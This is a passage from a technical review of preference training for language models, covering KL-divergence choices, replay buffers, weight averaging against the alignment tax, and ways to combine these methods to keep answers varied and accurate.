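The main risk of such penalties, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) explains, is that a model trained to cover everything the reference might write can leave probability on poor answers. Li and colleagues limit this risk by storing only correct answers, but a preference judge can't guarantee that an answer is correct. In a summary of earlier DPO experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues report that forward KL gave the most variety but lower accuracy, while the usual KL gave less variety but higher accuracy. Other divergences lie between the two.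 *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites results in which moving towards forward KL increased diversity but reduced precision.

### Protecting general abilities

A policy can also forget abilities that the training prompts don't exercise. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), an early model trained on human preferences, lost some performance on language benchmarks, and its developers mixed pretraining text into the updates to reduce the decline. This replays the model's oldest training data. It requires extra computation and access to the pretraining corpus, which many developers don't publish.

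Weight averaging needs neither. After preference training, the developer blends each weight of the original model with the corresponding weight of the trained one:

new weights = (1 − a) · original weights + a · trained weights

The developer can change *a* to try different compromises without training again. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and several other methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. Averaging gave the best trade-off between reward and retained abilities in nearly every comparison.

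The team also compared averaging with replay of pretraining text, using up to four times as much replayed text as preference-training data. Replay did better on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest that the replayed text covered too little, since it was only about 0.03% of the pretraining corpus.

This is weak evidence against replay in general. The buffer held random pretraining text rather than answers chosen to represent particular skills, and the experiment used one small model from 2023. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a buffer can sometimes protect a skill it doesn't cover. Their stored answers were all database queries, yet the model kept its score in mathematics. Staying close to the original answers on the training prompts may have limited changes elsewhere, although the usual KL penalty did not.

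Averaging also improved a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. With a separate value of a for each third of the network, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and scores on all three groups of language tasks improved slightly. The team did not measure variety. Averaging the weights of two models is not the same as averaging their answer probabilities, so it may not restore a lost solution mode.

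### Combining these remedies with replay

Choosing preference pairs for variety is the best-tested method to combine with replay. In DIVE, using this selection with a pool of old answers kept correct solutions more varied than either did alone. Samuel and colleagues similarly found that ReDiPO's gains depended on both its selection rule and the rewritten answers from the pretrained model.

*DyJR* combined a covering penalty with a rolling buffer, while Li and colleagues used a permanent store. A system could use both a rolling buffer of recent answers for accuracy and a small permanent store for modes that the recent answers no longer contain.

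Replacing the reference in DPO replay resets every stored pair's margin to zero. EntroPO could help with this problem because its margin after a replacement is λ times the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. With λ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer has a log-probability 100 lower than the rejected one gets a weight of 0.73, and in the opposite case the weight is 0.27. Replay would then give more weight to preferences the policy has lost. But longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so pairs with long chosen answers would also get more weight. Yu and colleagues did not test stored pairs from earlier rounds.

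Petrenko and colleagues came closest to testing entropy control with replay. They made two passes over each batch of answers before discarding it, whereas a replay buffer can reuse answers for much longer. Weight averaging is easier to add, because a developer can apply it after any training run, with or without replay. Rho and colleagues used both in their DPO baseline for robots but did not test them separately.
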